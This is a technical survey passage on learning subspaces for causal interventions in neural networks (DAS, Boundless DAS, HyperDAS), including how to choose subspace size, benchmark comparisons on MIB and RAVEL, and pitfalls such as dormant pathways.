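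They illustrate the idea with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it outputs True if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. On the inputs (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is False. On the source inputs (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the first input's value with its value from the source should change the output to True. Copying neuron 1 from the source gives a sum of 1.54 and copying neuron 2 gives 0.94, so neither works. Each input is spread across both neurons but has its own direction, so undoing the rotation gives one coordinate for each input. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back raises the sum to 1.88, which changes the output to True.

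Subspaces can overlap if the experimenter trains them separately. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose a pronoun for someone mentioned earlier, such as a technician. A model might use the pronoun the text gave the technician, the most recent pronoun, or the one that fits the job's stereotype. They built three datasets. In each dataset's source inputs, two of these mechanisms predict the same pronoun and the third predicts a different one. They trained a separate rotation for each mechanism, using a version of DAS that also learns k.

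Trinley and colleagues then tested each rotation on all three datasets. In Gemma-2-9B, the rotation for the most recent pronoun had an IIA of 0.99 on the dataset that isolates this mechanism and 0.12 and 0.00 on the others, as expected of a subspace specific to that mechanism. The other two rotations tended to score high or low on the same datasets across the models, and they conclude that these two behave like one overlapping subspace. Without the cross-test, high scores for each rotation on its own dataset could have been mistaken for evidence of three distinct mechanisms.

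Another variant, multi-task DAS, keeps the loss term that trains the swap to change the chosen attribute and adds one that trains it to leave answers about other attributes unchanged. Li and colleagues used it to find a subspace for the language spoken in a city, separate from the city's country, continent and time zone. On held-out pairs the IIA was only 14.3%. Swaps worked about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. These high scores are weak evidence that the subspace carries language, because a swap between two cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention that does nothing would also pass.

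DAS forces the blocks to be perpendicular, which assumes that the network represents different variables along perpendicular directions. Under superposition, these directions are only nearly perpendicular, so DAS may have to assign some of one variable's information to another's block.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

The main experiment in the 2023 paper used the task with two pairs of objects. Each object was a random vector, and the network had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons with ReLU activations. After training on 1.92 million examples, it answered every test example correctly, including those with vectors that were not in the training data. The experiment tested whether the network did this by computing whether each pair matched and then comparing the two results.

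To find out, Geiger and colleagues trained DAS with one subspace for each of these two intermediate variables. They compared it with two ways of assigning the variables to neurons. One was a brute-force search over blocks of adjacent neurons. The other replaced the learned rotation with the nearest alignment to individual neurons. The table gives the IIA for both variables together, where chance is about 0.5.

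| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 neurons, 1 dimension per variable | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 16 neurons, 2 dimensions per variable | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 16 neurons, 8 dimensions per variable | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 32 neurons, 16 dimensions per variable | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Brute-force search over neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Nearest alignment to neurons | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

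In the first layer, DAS reached a perfect score, compared with 0.60 for the best block of neurons. Scores fell towards chance in later layers, as expected if the network had already combined the two results into an answer.

The perfect score used eight dimensions for each of the two variables, so their subspaces together filled the entire 16-dimensional layer. The result with two dimensions per variable is more impressive for finding small mediators, because a quarter of the layer was enough for an IIA of 0.97.

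The comparison with neurons is also weaker than it looks, because the brute-force search tried only 32 candidates. It missed better sets, since the nearest alignment also assigns variables to neurons and scored higher, at 0.73. The search took 31 seconds, while DAS took 502. The paper estimates that trying every set would have taken about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or 19 years. The experiment shows that DAS found a much better alignment than a limited search over neurons did, but it does not show how good the best set of neurons is.

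The reported scores are the best of three seeds on the training pairs. Overfitting is unlikely to explain them, since each rotation has at most 1,024 trained parameters and there were 640,000 pairs. DAS also failed, as it should have, when the causal model's variable was the identity of the first object, with IIA staying between 0.49 and 0.55 in every layer.

Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the subspace for "the first pair matches" only stored the objects and a later layer compared them. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one within that subspace to find the first object's identity. IIA was again at chance, so the network seems to represent the comparison itself.

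The same test gave a different result in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that behaved like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. A second rotation inside that subspace recovered the identities of the words with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore held the two words, and the network could work out their relation from them later. So perfect IIA for a variable doesn't show that the network has already computed that variable at the site.

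As a further check, they ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance. DAS couldn't raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take the result on small networks as reassurance that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. The result on large networks is less reassuring, since a wide layer evidently has some directions that work by accident.

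This early result comes from a very small network trained on an artificial task. It showed that a learned rotation can reveal a variable that is hard to see in individual neurons, but it is weak evidence of how often variables in a large language model occupy such simple subspaces.

### Bases learned from activations alone

DAS isn't the only way to learn directions. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues distinguish supervised methods like DAS from unsupervised ones, which look for structure in the activations without reference to a causal model. Principal component analysis (PCA) collects the states from many inputs and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a state h into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and back again.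 Its training loss is

‖dec(enc(h)) − h‖₂ + λ‖enc(h)‖₁,

where enc and dec are the two translations. The first term measures how well the state survives the round trip, and the second penalises using many features at once.

Principal component analysis and autoencoders learn a basis without running interventions, so the basis doesn't depend on how a swap would affect the output. After training, the basis stays fixed, as it does with neurons, and the experimenter looks for mediators by selecting from it with a mask or some other search.

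In the two-neuron network, PCA misses the direction at 45° because the states vary more in ways that don't affect the output. The three states in the example, (3, 1), (2, 6) and (6, 2), vary most along a direction at 123°, which is the first principal component. The second lies at 33°. Swapping the first component changes the output by 1.39 on pair 1 and −0.23 on pair 2, and swapping the second changes it by 2.61 and 4.23. The target change is 4 for both pairs, so a mask over principal components would have to select both components, which amounts to copying the whole state.

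A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a variable's value from the state, and the directions it uses can also be swapped. Because it learns from the variable's labels but not from interventions, it may pick out information in the state that the network never uses.

An unsupervised basis needs no causal model and can be used for many questions, whereas DAS needs a hypothesis and new training for every variable and site. Because the basis is fixed before any effects are measured, it also can't adapt to the pairs used as evidence. But supervision helps considerably in finding a given variable, and Mueller and colleagues treat the DAS scores in MIB as a target for unsupervised methods. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports, however, that a newer unsupervised basis is often competitive.

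## Choosing how many dimensions to swap

DAS trains the directions it swaps, but the experimenter sets their number, k, in advance. A high IIA at k = 64 shows that a 64-dimensional subspace is enough at that site, but eight dimensions might also be enough, and training only at k = 64 doesn't test this. To find the smallest subspace, researchers either repeat the training at several sizes or train the size along with the directions.

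### Sweeping over k

In a sweep, the experimenter trains a separate rotation for each of several values of k and plots held-out IIA against k. The curve usually rises while the subspace is too small to hold the variable, then levels off. The experimenter chooses the smallest k whose IIA reaches a threshold.

The threshold can greatly change how many dimensions are chosen. In the first layer of the hierarchical equality network, one, two and eight dimensions per variable gave IIAs of 0.88, 0.97 and 1.00. Of these three sizes, the smallest that meets a threshold of 0.85 is one dimension, compared with two for 0.95 and eight for 0.99.

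The curve can also fall as k grows, because a larger subspace copies more information that the swap should leave alone. A dip can also come from one bad training run, so it helps to run several seeds at each size. A small test set can't separate sizes with similar scores, since an IIA of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 64 held-out pairs, compared with 0.01 with 1,000.

The number of dimensions that scores highest may be only slightly better than a much smaller number, as *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows. The paper trained subspaces of one to 32 dimensions to flip a classifier's judgment of whether a language model's answer was correct. The score was AUC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 when a classifier ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. For GPT-2, AUC peaked at 0.762 with five dimensions, compared with 0.751 with one and 0.735 with 32. The paper made the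 swaps in stored activations and didn't run the rest of GPT-2 on the results, so the sweep measures how many dimensions the classifier needs, which may differ from how many the model uses.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of arithmetic with numbers in text and images, used an explicit stopping rule. It trained subspaces of 16, 22 and 32 dimensions for the same number of epochs, and chose the smallest that kept at least 90% of the 32-dimensional score in all four conditions (addition and subtraction, each in text and images). The 16-dimensional subspace fell short in two conditions, so the study chose 22. It did not test any sizes between 16 and 22, so a smaller subspace, even one with 17 dimensions, might also have passed. A report that uses a relative threshold like this also needs to give the reference score, because a subspace can keep 90% of a poor score and still perform poorly.

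Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability at Scale* that trying every subspace size for a state with 1,024 dimensions would require 1,024 training runs per site, and that skipping sizes risks missing a good subspace.

### Training a mask over rotated coordinates

One alternative is to train a full rotation Q together with a mask m over the rotated coordinates. The patched state is

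ĥ = Qᵀ[(1 − m) ⊙ Qh_b + m ⊙ Qh_s].

This is the mixture used for neuron masks, applied after the rotation, with the same size penalty and rounding. k is the number of ones in the rounded mask. Stanford NLP's documentation for a library of interventions, *pyvene.models.interventions*, lists a trained mask of this kind separately from Boundless DAS.

If the mask values come from a sigmoid, the penalty has to act on the sigmoid's output. A penalty on the absolute value of its input would pull the input towards zero, where the sigmoid equals one half and the coordinate is only half swapped.

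Because Q is trained, it can place the useful coordinates first. The mask then only has to specify how many coordinates to swap, starting from the first, and doesn't need a separate switch for each one.

### Boundless DAS

Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains that stopping point. For several variables, it divides the rotated coordinates into consecutive blocks. The mask value of coordinate i for variable j is

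M_j(i) = σ((i − b_j)/β) · σ((b_{j+1} − i)/β),

where b_j and b_{j+1} are the trained boundaries of the block, σ is the sigmoid function and β is the temperature. The first factor is close to 1 well above the lower boundary, and the second is close to 1 well below the upper one. The table gives the mask for a block with boundaries at 0 and 100.5.

| Temperature β | Coordinate 50 | Coordinate 100 | Coordinate 101 | Coordinate 150 |
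|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 50, moving the boundary changes the mask on many coordinates, so the loss gives a useful gradient for choosing how many dimensions to swap. But the swap then mixes base and source values along most directions. Wu and colleagues lower the temperature steadily from 50 to 0.1 during training, which brings the mixture close to an ordinary swap, and round the mask before the final evaluation.

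The loss in the 2023 paper contains only the cross-entropy with the causal model's predictions. It favours a smaller block when extra coordinates interfere with the right answer, but gives no credit for dropping coordinates that make no difference. The code in Wu (2023), in *Boundless DAS*, a tutorial that reproduces part of the study, adds a size penalty. With one variable and a lower boundary of zero, the loss is

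L = cross-entropy + λ · b/d,

where b/d is the share of the state inside the boundary and λ is 1. In a state of 4,096 dimensions, dropping one dimension lowers the penalty by about 0.00024, so it is worth dropping if the cross-entropy rises by less than that. The choice of λ therefore plays the same role as the threshold in a sweep.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a penalty weight of 0.05 and at most 128 candidate dimensions to find a subspace that distinguishes low-frequency from high-frequency inputs. The IIA was 1.0 in every model. The learned size fell from about 29 dimensions in Pythia-70m, a small language model whose state has 512 dimensions, to about 12 in Pythia-1.4b, whose state has 2,048. The sizes learned for low-to-high and high-to-low swaps differed by at most four dimensions. Because the swaps worked, about 12 dimensions is a credible upper limit for this variable in Pythia-1.4b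 on the input pairs tested. Training ordinary DAS at smaller sizes would show whether fewer were enough.

### Choosing the site with HyperDAS

Boundless DAS learns how many dimensions to swap at one site, so the experimenter still has to search over layers and token positions. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of positions. It trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's states on both inputs, then pairs positions in the source text with positions in the base text.

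The hypernetwork also adapts the subspace to the concept. It computes a vector v and reflects a fixed set of directions with the matrix

H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv).

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the number of directions stays the same. Sun and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional state and settled on 128. They chose both this number and the layer by hand. HyperDAS therefore automates the search over tokens but does not find the smallest subspace.

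They tested HyperDAS in Llama 3 (8B) on RAVEL, a benchmark about the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. The score averages how often a swap changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone. HyperDAS scored 84.7 with a separate hypernetwork for each type of entity and 80.7 with a single hypernetwork for all types, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS at a fixed token. For Nobel laureates and occupations, HyperDAS was slightly worse at changing the intended attribute, so its whole gain came from changing the other attributes less often. Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation per epoch as multi-task DAS in the one task they compared.

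The comparison doesn't hold the mediator's size constant. Multi-task DAS intervened at one token, whereas HyperDAS selected several tokens in 53% of cases, and each extra token adds 128 coordinates. The most accurate version of HyperDAS also tended to read from the last token of a city's name in the source and write to the second-to-last token in the base. A version that had to treat the two inputs alike scored 76.9, so most of the improvement depended on treating them differently.

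An automatic search can also find shortcuts. Sun and colleagues had to hide the attribute that the base prompt asks about from the hypernetwork, which could otherwise learn to intervene only when the answer should change. They also penalised matching one source token to many base tokens. Without that penalty, training found mixtures that scored about 94% but failed when the researchers rounded the matches to one token each.

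### The price-tagging study

Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS to study Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. In 2023, they struggled to find reasoning tasks with intermediate steps that open models of this size could do, so they settled on a simple one, in which the model says "yes" if a price lies between two limits and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right about 85% of the time.

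They compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly. Each IIA below is the highest across the layers and token positions they searched, using the best of three seeds. The last column gives the approximate score for a random rotation.

| Causal model | Variable to swap | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
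| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits together | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In one example, the base price is $1.50 and the limits are $2.50 and $7.50, so the answer is "no". The source price is $9.50 and the limits are $3.50 and $8.50, so the answer is also "no". But the source price is above its lower limit. Swapping that fact into the base should give "yes", because the base price is already below its upper limit.

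The first two causal models fit much better than the other two. They are compatible with each other, since the first is the second with one variable left out. The low scores for the other two are evidence against them only at the sites and in the linear subspaces searched.

In runs where the boundary did not shrink to zero, each variable took up 5–10% of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. IIA remained stable as the boundary narrowed, so much of the original block was unnecessary. Still, 200 dimensions is a lot for a yes-or-no variable, and the study did not test a range of smaller sizes to find where the swap would fail.

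Wu and colleagues then froze the learned rotation and changed the prompts:

- A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94. With limits of $2.51 and $5.51, it had 0.95.
- Adding irrelevant sentences at the start of the prompt gave 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the same causal model on ordinary prompts.
- Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" also gave 0.83.

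These tests matter because Boundless DAS also found apparent structure in a version of the model with random weights. The IIA for that version reached 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, but fell to zero in all the tests with changed prompts. The Alpaca subspaces passed those tests, which is better evidence than their original scores that they carry something the model uses. These results cover only one family of prompts in a model that is now old and weak.

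### Half the state, but little transfer

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also used Boundless DAS to search for a carried digit, but with a very different result. The study used two checkpoints of Olmo 3 (7B), an open model whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. The first was saved after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and the second at the end of training, which included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Both checkpoints solve additions by writing out the steps.

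The pairs were chosen so that changing the carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. A swap counted as successful only if the entire answer matched the prediction.

| Measure | Earlier checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Held-out interchange accuracy | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

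The strict scoring explains little of the failure, because the target digit itself rarely changed. Each checkpoint had only 64 held-out pairs, so the 95% intervals for interchange accuracy are wide (roughly 0–8% and 7–23%), but even their upper ends are far too low to support the hypothesis.

A subspace's size is an upper limit on the size of the smallest mediator only if swapping the subspace works. No size passed here, so the search gives no estimate of how many dimensions the carry needs, and the result is not evidence that the carry occupies half of the state. The failure is also not obvious from the size alone. In Wu and colleagues' unsuccessful runs, the boundaries ended at zero, but here they stayed near the middle. That could happen if they started there and moving them had little effect on the loss.

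The search failed to find a transferable carry even when it could swap about 2,100 dimensions at its best site. This makes a shortage of dimensions a less likely explanation for the failure, although the optimiser could have missed a much smaller subspace that works. The search also covered only four layers and two positions.

In the same study, linear probes predicted the incoming carry from the state at the end of the prompt with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. The state therefore contained some information about the carry, though not necessarily in a form the model used. Whole-state patching also failed. After a search over 31 layer boundaries, the main test copied the states of eight tokens and never produced the predicted answer on 64 new pairs. DAS's optimiser is therefore unlikely to be the only problem. The model may also spread the carry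 across more tokens or layers than either intervention covered.

### Sizes in the pronoun study

In their study of how models choose pronouns, Trinley and colleagues used Boundless DAS to avoid a manual search over k. They trained it at every second layer and chose the best layer for each of the three mechanisms. The highest IIAs ranged from 0.60 for stereotypes in OLMo-2-1B to 1.00 for both the most recent pronoun and the technician's stated pronoun in Gemma-2-9B.

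This removed the manual search, but the paper doesn't report how many dimensions the learned subspaces had. They may not have been small, since the training loss was cross-entropy with no stated size penalty. The paper is also inconsistent about where the mechanisms are. For OLMo-2-7B, one table places the three mechanisms at layers 14, 14 and 16, and another places them at layers 8, 6 and 0.

Trinley and colleagues also report that a weighted combination of the three mechanisms closely reproduces the models' pronoun probabilities, with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. This result doesn't fill the gap, because they fitted the combination using whole-state patches and no learned rotation.

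### Reporting the size

A claim about the smallest subspace should include its size, site, threshold, seeds and held-out score. For example, a paper might state that "at layer 10, on the last token, 24 dimensions were the fewest tested that reached an IIA of 0.90 in all three seeds, with scores of 0.91 to 0.93 on 1,000 held-out pairs." If the intervention covers several tokens, the size should include the dimensions at every token.

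The experimenter should choose the threshold before looking at the curve. Reporting the next smaller size tested and its score also helps, because a small subspace can reach the threshold for reasons unrelated to the variable, and a larger one can miss it because training went wrong. After Boundless DAS, a short sweep of ordinary DAS at and below the learned size can provide this comparison. If no size reaches the threshold, the experimenter should report the range searched and the best score, and should not present the final boundary as the variable's size.

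## What a learned basis gains on benchmarks

Most of the studies so far trained DAS on a single task, so it is hard to tell how much the learned directions contribute. In MIB's causal-variable track, Mueller and colleagues address this by testing DAS and several fixed bases on the same variables, sites and input pairs. Two earlier benchmarks, RAVEL and CausalGym, make similar comparisons on narrower sets of tasks.

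### Tasks, methods and scores

The track has five tasks:

- **Multiple choice** (Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5): the position of the right answer, and its letter.
- **School science questions** (Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1): the same two variables.
- **Two-digit addition** (Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1): the carried 1.
- **Facts about cities** (Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1): country, continent and language.
- **IOI** (GPT-2 small): the position and the identity of the repeated name.

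Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with whole-state patching and with masks over neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder features. Except in IOI, they intervene on the residual stream at one of a few token positions. They use public autoencoders that other researchers had already trained. An autoencoder never reproduces a state exactly, so they add back its error on the base input. Anything the autoencoder fails to encode therefore keeps its base value, whichever features the mask selects.

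Each layer's score comes from the token position that scores highest. The table gives the IIA in per cent, averaged over layers and types of input pair, with the best layer in brackets. The average shows how widely a method works across the network, while the best layer shows whether it works well anywhere. A variable that exists in only a few layers will have a low average even if the method is perfect.

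| Variable and model | DAS | Neuron mask | PCA mask | Autoencoder mask | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Answer position, multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer letter, multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
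| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

### Where the learned directions help

DAS has the highest average in every row except the last, where all the methods are near chance. At the best layer, its lead over neuron masks is largest for answer position (18 points) and continent (14 points). Whole-state patching does badly on both because the state at the site also carries information that the swap should leave unchanged. For answer position, this is the right answer's letter, and for continent, it is the city's country and language.

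The answer letter is the opposite case. After the last layer, copying the whole state at the last token always produces the source's answer. This method therefore scores 100 at its best layer, compared with 97 for DAS, which could copy only half of the dimensions. DAS still has a much higher average because it can separate the letter from the position in earlier layers.

Neuron masks are a strong baseline. They come within two points of DAS for the country variable at the best layer, and they match or beat autoencoder masks almost everywhere in the table. Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than neurons for finding these variables. Principal components do especially badly on multiple choice, perhaps because the task has only about 100 examples to estimate them from.

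For IOI, the scores are squared errors, so lower is better. The causal model predicts the logit difference as 0.048 + 2.005p + 0.768t, where p and t are normally 1 and become −1 when a patch inverts the position or identity of the repeated name, respectively. For position, DAS (2.20) and neuron masks (2.22) nearly tie. For identity, DAS scores 2.08, neuron masks 2.35, and the best whole head 2.82. But with an error of 2.08, the predicted logit difference is typically off by 1.44, almost as much as the 1.54 change that inverting the name's identity should cause. Some of this error may come from differences between sentences that the formula leaves out, but its size makes DAS's lead hard to interpret.

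### Size and supervision

The comparison does not control for mediator size. Mueller and colleagues set the number of DAS dimensions by hand: 16 for answer position and the carry, 32 for the IOI variables, an eighth of the residual stream for facts about cities, and half of it for the answer letter. The masks had no size penalty, so training did not discourage them from including harmless units. The scores therefore can't show which basis gives the smallest mediator. The best evidence for a small learned mediator is the result for answer position in Llama-3.1, where 16 of 4,096 dimensions scored higher than a mask that could use any number of neurons.

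DAS also uses the causal model's predictions to learn its directions, whereas the masks use them only to select from an existing basis. In Llama-3.1, DAS trains 65,536 parameters for 16 directions, compared with 4,096 for a neuron mask. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that DAS came out ahead. Autoencoders are designed to find features without supervision, and DAS's lead doesn't show that they do this badly.

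### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the city task and the test that Sun and colleagues later used for HyperDAS. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the test to autoencoders. In one of its examples, the model should place Paris in Japan but still complete a sentence about the city's language with "French".

In this example, the base input is about Paris and the source input is about Tokyo. The experimenter copies the part of the state that is supposed to carry the country, then measures two things:

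- **Cause:** how often prompts about the country now get the source's answer, "Japan".
- **Isolation:** how often prompts about each other attribute keep the base answer, such as "French", averaged over those attributes.

An intervention that does nothing has a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 100, so its average is about 50. An average score in the fifties is therefore at most about ten points better than doing nothing.

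Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 (7B). The table gives their results for cities that were not in the training data, averaged over six attributes. The multi-task versions add a loss term for isolation.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| Autoencoder features | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Neuron mask | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
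| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

The autoencoder's average is barely better than doing nothing. Its features leave the other attributes alone mostly because they rarely change anything.

These results also help separate the effect of the basis from that of the training signal, because the neuron mask and DAS learn from the same kind of swaps and the same intended answers. Learning the directions adds 5.3 points with the ordinary loss and 11.6 with the multi-task loss, so a learned basis seems to help most when training also penalises unwanted changes. The choice of loss matters about as much as the basis, since a neuron mask with the multi-task loss scores nearly as high as ordinary DAS. Multi-task DAS improves isolation but changes the intended attribute less often than ordinary DAS does.

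A larger subspace generally raises the cause score and lowers isolation. Huang and colleagues report that multi-task DAS can score highly with about 4% of the dimensions, but that larger subspaces, such as 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions, scored better for most attributes. The highest-scoring subspace may therefore be much larger than a high score requires.

Multi-task DAS could separate the attributes language and continent, but not country and language, or latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from how the model stores these facts. But all five look for neurons or linear subspaces, so a method that uses a different kind of map might do better.

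Scores can also depend on whether the test entities appeared in training. For the year a laureate won the Nobel Prize, multi-task DAS had a cause score of 27.4 on new prompts about laureates seen in training and 4.0 on new laureates. Similarly, a linear classifier had perfect accuracy on laureates seen in training and 8% on others. Training can evidently find directions that identify particular people without finding a general representation of the year.

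### What a middling score can mean

An IIA of 60% can have several explanations. The score of an intervention that does nothing is worth checking first, because it can be 50% on a balanced test.

For the carry in Llama-3.1, DAS probably found the wrong variable. Half of MIB's pairs for this task are like 17 + 75 = 92 with 11 + 71 = 82 as the source. Replacing the carry with the source's value should change 92 to 82, which is also the source's answer, so a subspace that encodes the tens digit of the answer would pass too. On these pairs, DAS seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers, but Mueller and colleagues found that it failed on random pairs, where replacing the carry and replacing the tens digit should give different answers. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, a subspace for the tens digit would score roughly 50%. The reported 54 (65) is close to that, so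 it is poor evidence that DAS partly found the carry.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, suggest a different algorithm for the same model. They studied prompts such as "Which month comes six months after August?" August is month 8, so the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Copying the relevant subspace from such a prompt into an ordinary addition prompt made the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

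Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the sum as positions on several circles, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. On the ten-step circle, adding 17 and 25 means starting at 7 and moving five steps to 2. On the 100-step circle, the same addition ends at 42. Because positions wrap around each circle, this method doesn't need a separate carry. The researchers did not search for a carry, so they can't rule one out, but their finding gives a plausible reason why none was found on MIB.

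The same study first learned directions, then used them to find a small mediator in a fixed basis. DAS located the sum in a subspace of up to 16 dimensions in the residual stream, just after the feed-forward block in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues then looked for units inside that block whose outputs pointed largely into this subspace, and found 28, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the block's other units to zero left it at 86%. The learned subspace and the 28 units thus correspond to the same step of the calculation at neighbouring sites.

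An intervention can score poorly because it targets the wrong site. In the task about months, the IIA for the starting month was nearly 100% just before the feed-forward block in layer 18 and about 80 points lower just after it. The answer's IIA rose to 100% after that layer. An experimenter who tested only the later site could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the starting month. Averaging over layers would also hide the result, since the variable is easy to swap in only part of the network.

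For ordinary addition, the IIA for the two numbers was only about 60% at the site where interventions on the starting month worked almost perfectly. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has already partly combined the numbers there. The units in the block support this explanation. About 17 of the 28 read the starting value and the number to be added separately in the tasks about months, weekdays and hours, but all 28 mix the two numbers in ordinary addition.

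Mueller and colleagues mention non-linear coding as another possible reason for the poor results on the carry. But a curved representation doesn't by itself make DAS fail, since a circle fits inside a two-dimensional linear subspace. The subspace may also be too small. Feucht and colleagues tried up to eight dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition, and the largest size usually scored highest. After a low score at one size, it therefore makes sense to test larger subspaces before searching for non-linear maps, which a later section covers.

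An average of 60% could mean that the hypothesis is true of only some inputs, with swaps working almost perfectly on one group and rarely on the rest. Li and colleagues look for such groups using the pairwise swaps described earlier. They link two inputs if the swap gives the predicted answer in both directions, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to recognise the group, which tests whether the division also holds for new inputs.

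One task gives Gemma-2 ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled a cup. The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the right statement and uses it to look up the name. Whole-state patching at layer 15 agreed with this hypothesis in both directions for only 24% of pairs. Sorting the inputs showed that the hypothesis worked well when the question was about one of the first three statements or the last, and badly for the six in between. On new inputs restricted to those four positions, 90% of swaps succeeded. Selecting the inputs with a classifier that used autoencoder features raised this to 98%. Most swaps between these positions should change the answer, so an intervention that did nothing could not score this high.

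A direction's failures can also reveal a variable missing from the causal model. In the task (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, the direction for the final answer worked within each of two groups of inputs but not between them. The groups differed in whether o₁ and o₂ were both true, so Li and colleagues added "o₁ and o₂" as a variable. DAS then found a nearly perfect direction for it at another site. They sorted the inputs again at an earlier site, which separated out o₁. Starting from only the final answer, they recovered the whole formula this way.

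High scores within a group may not show that an intervention works. When o₁ and o₂ are both true, the final answer is always true, so swapping the answer between two such inputs should change nothing, and an intervention that does nothing would score 100%. The same problem affects the results for language in Llama-3.1, where swaps rarely worked between languages. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Llama 2: on new prompts, multi-task DAS left a city's other attributes unchanged 90% of the time but changed the language correctly only 20% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the method isolated the language subspace by discarding much of the information about which language it was.

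## When a learned part has more effect than the whole state

Swapping a learned direction sometimes changes the output more than swapping the whole state that contains it. Researchers usually treat a larger change as better evidence that the swapped part carries the variable, but in this case it is unclear whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the search that found the direction.

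### Activating a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way a swap can mislead, using a network with three hidden neurons. An input x sets the state to (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the network returns x.

Neuron 1 is called disconnected because it changes with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is called dormant because it is always 0, though it would affect the output if it changed. Neuron 3 carries the input to the output. The table shows the results for a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

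| What is copied from the source run | State after patching | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | +4 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −4 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |

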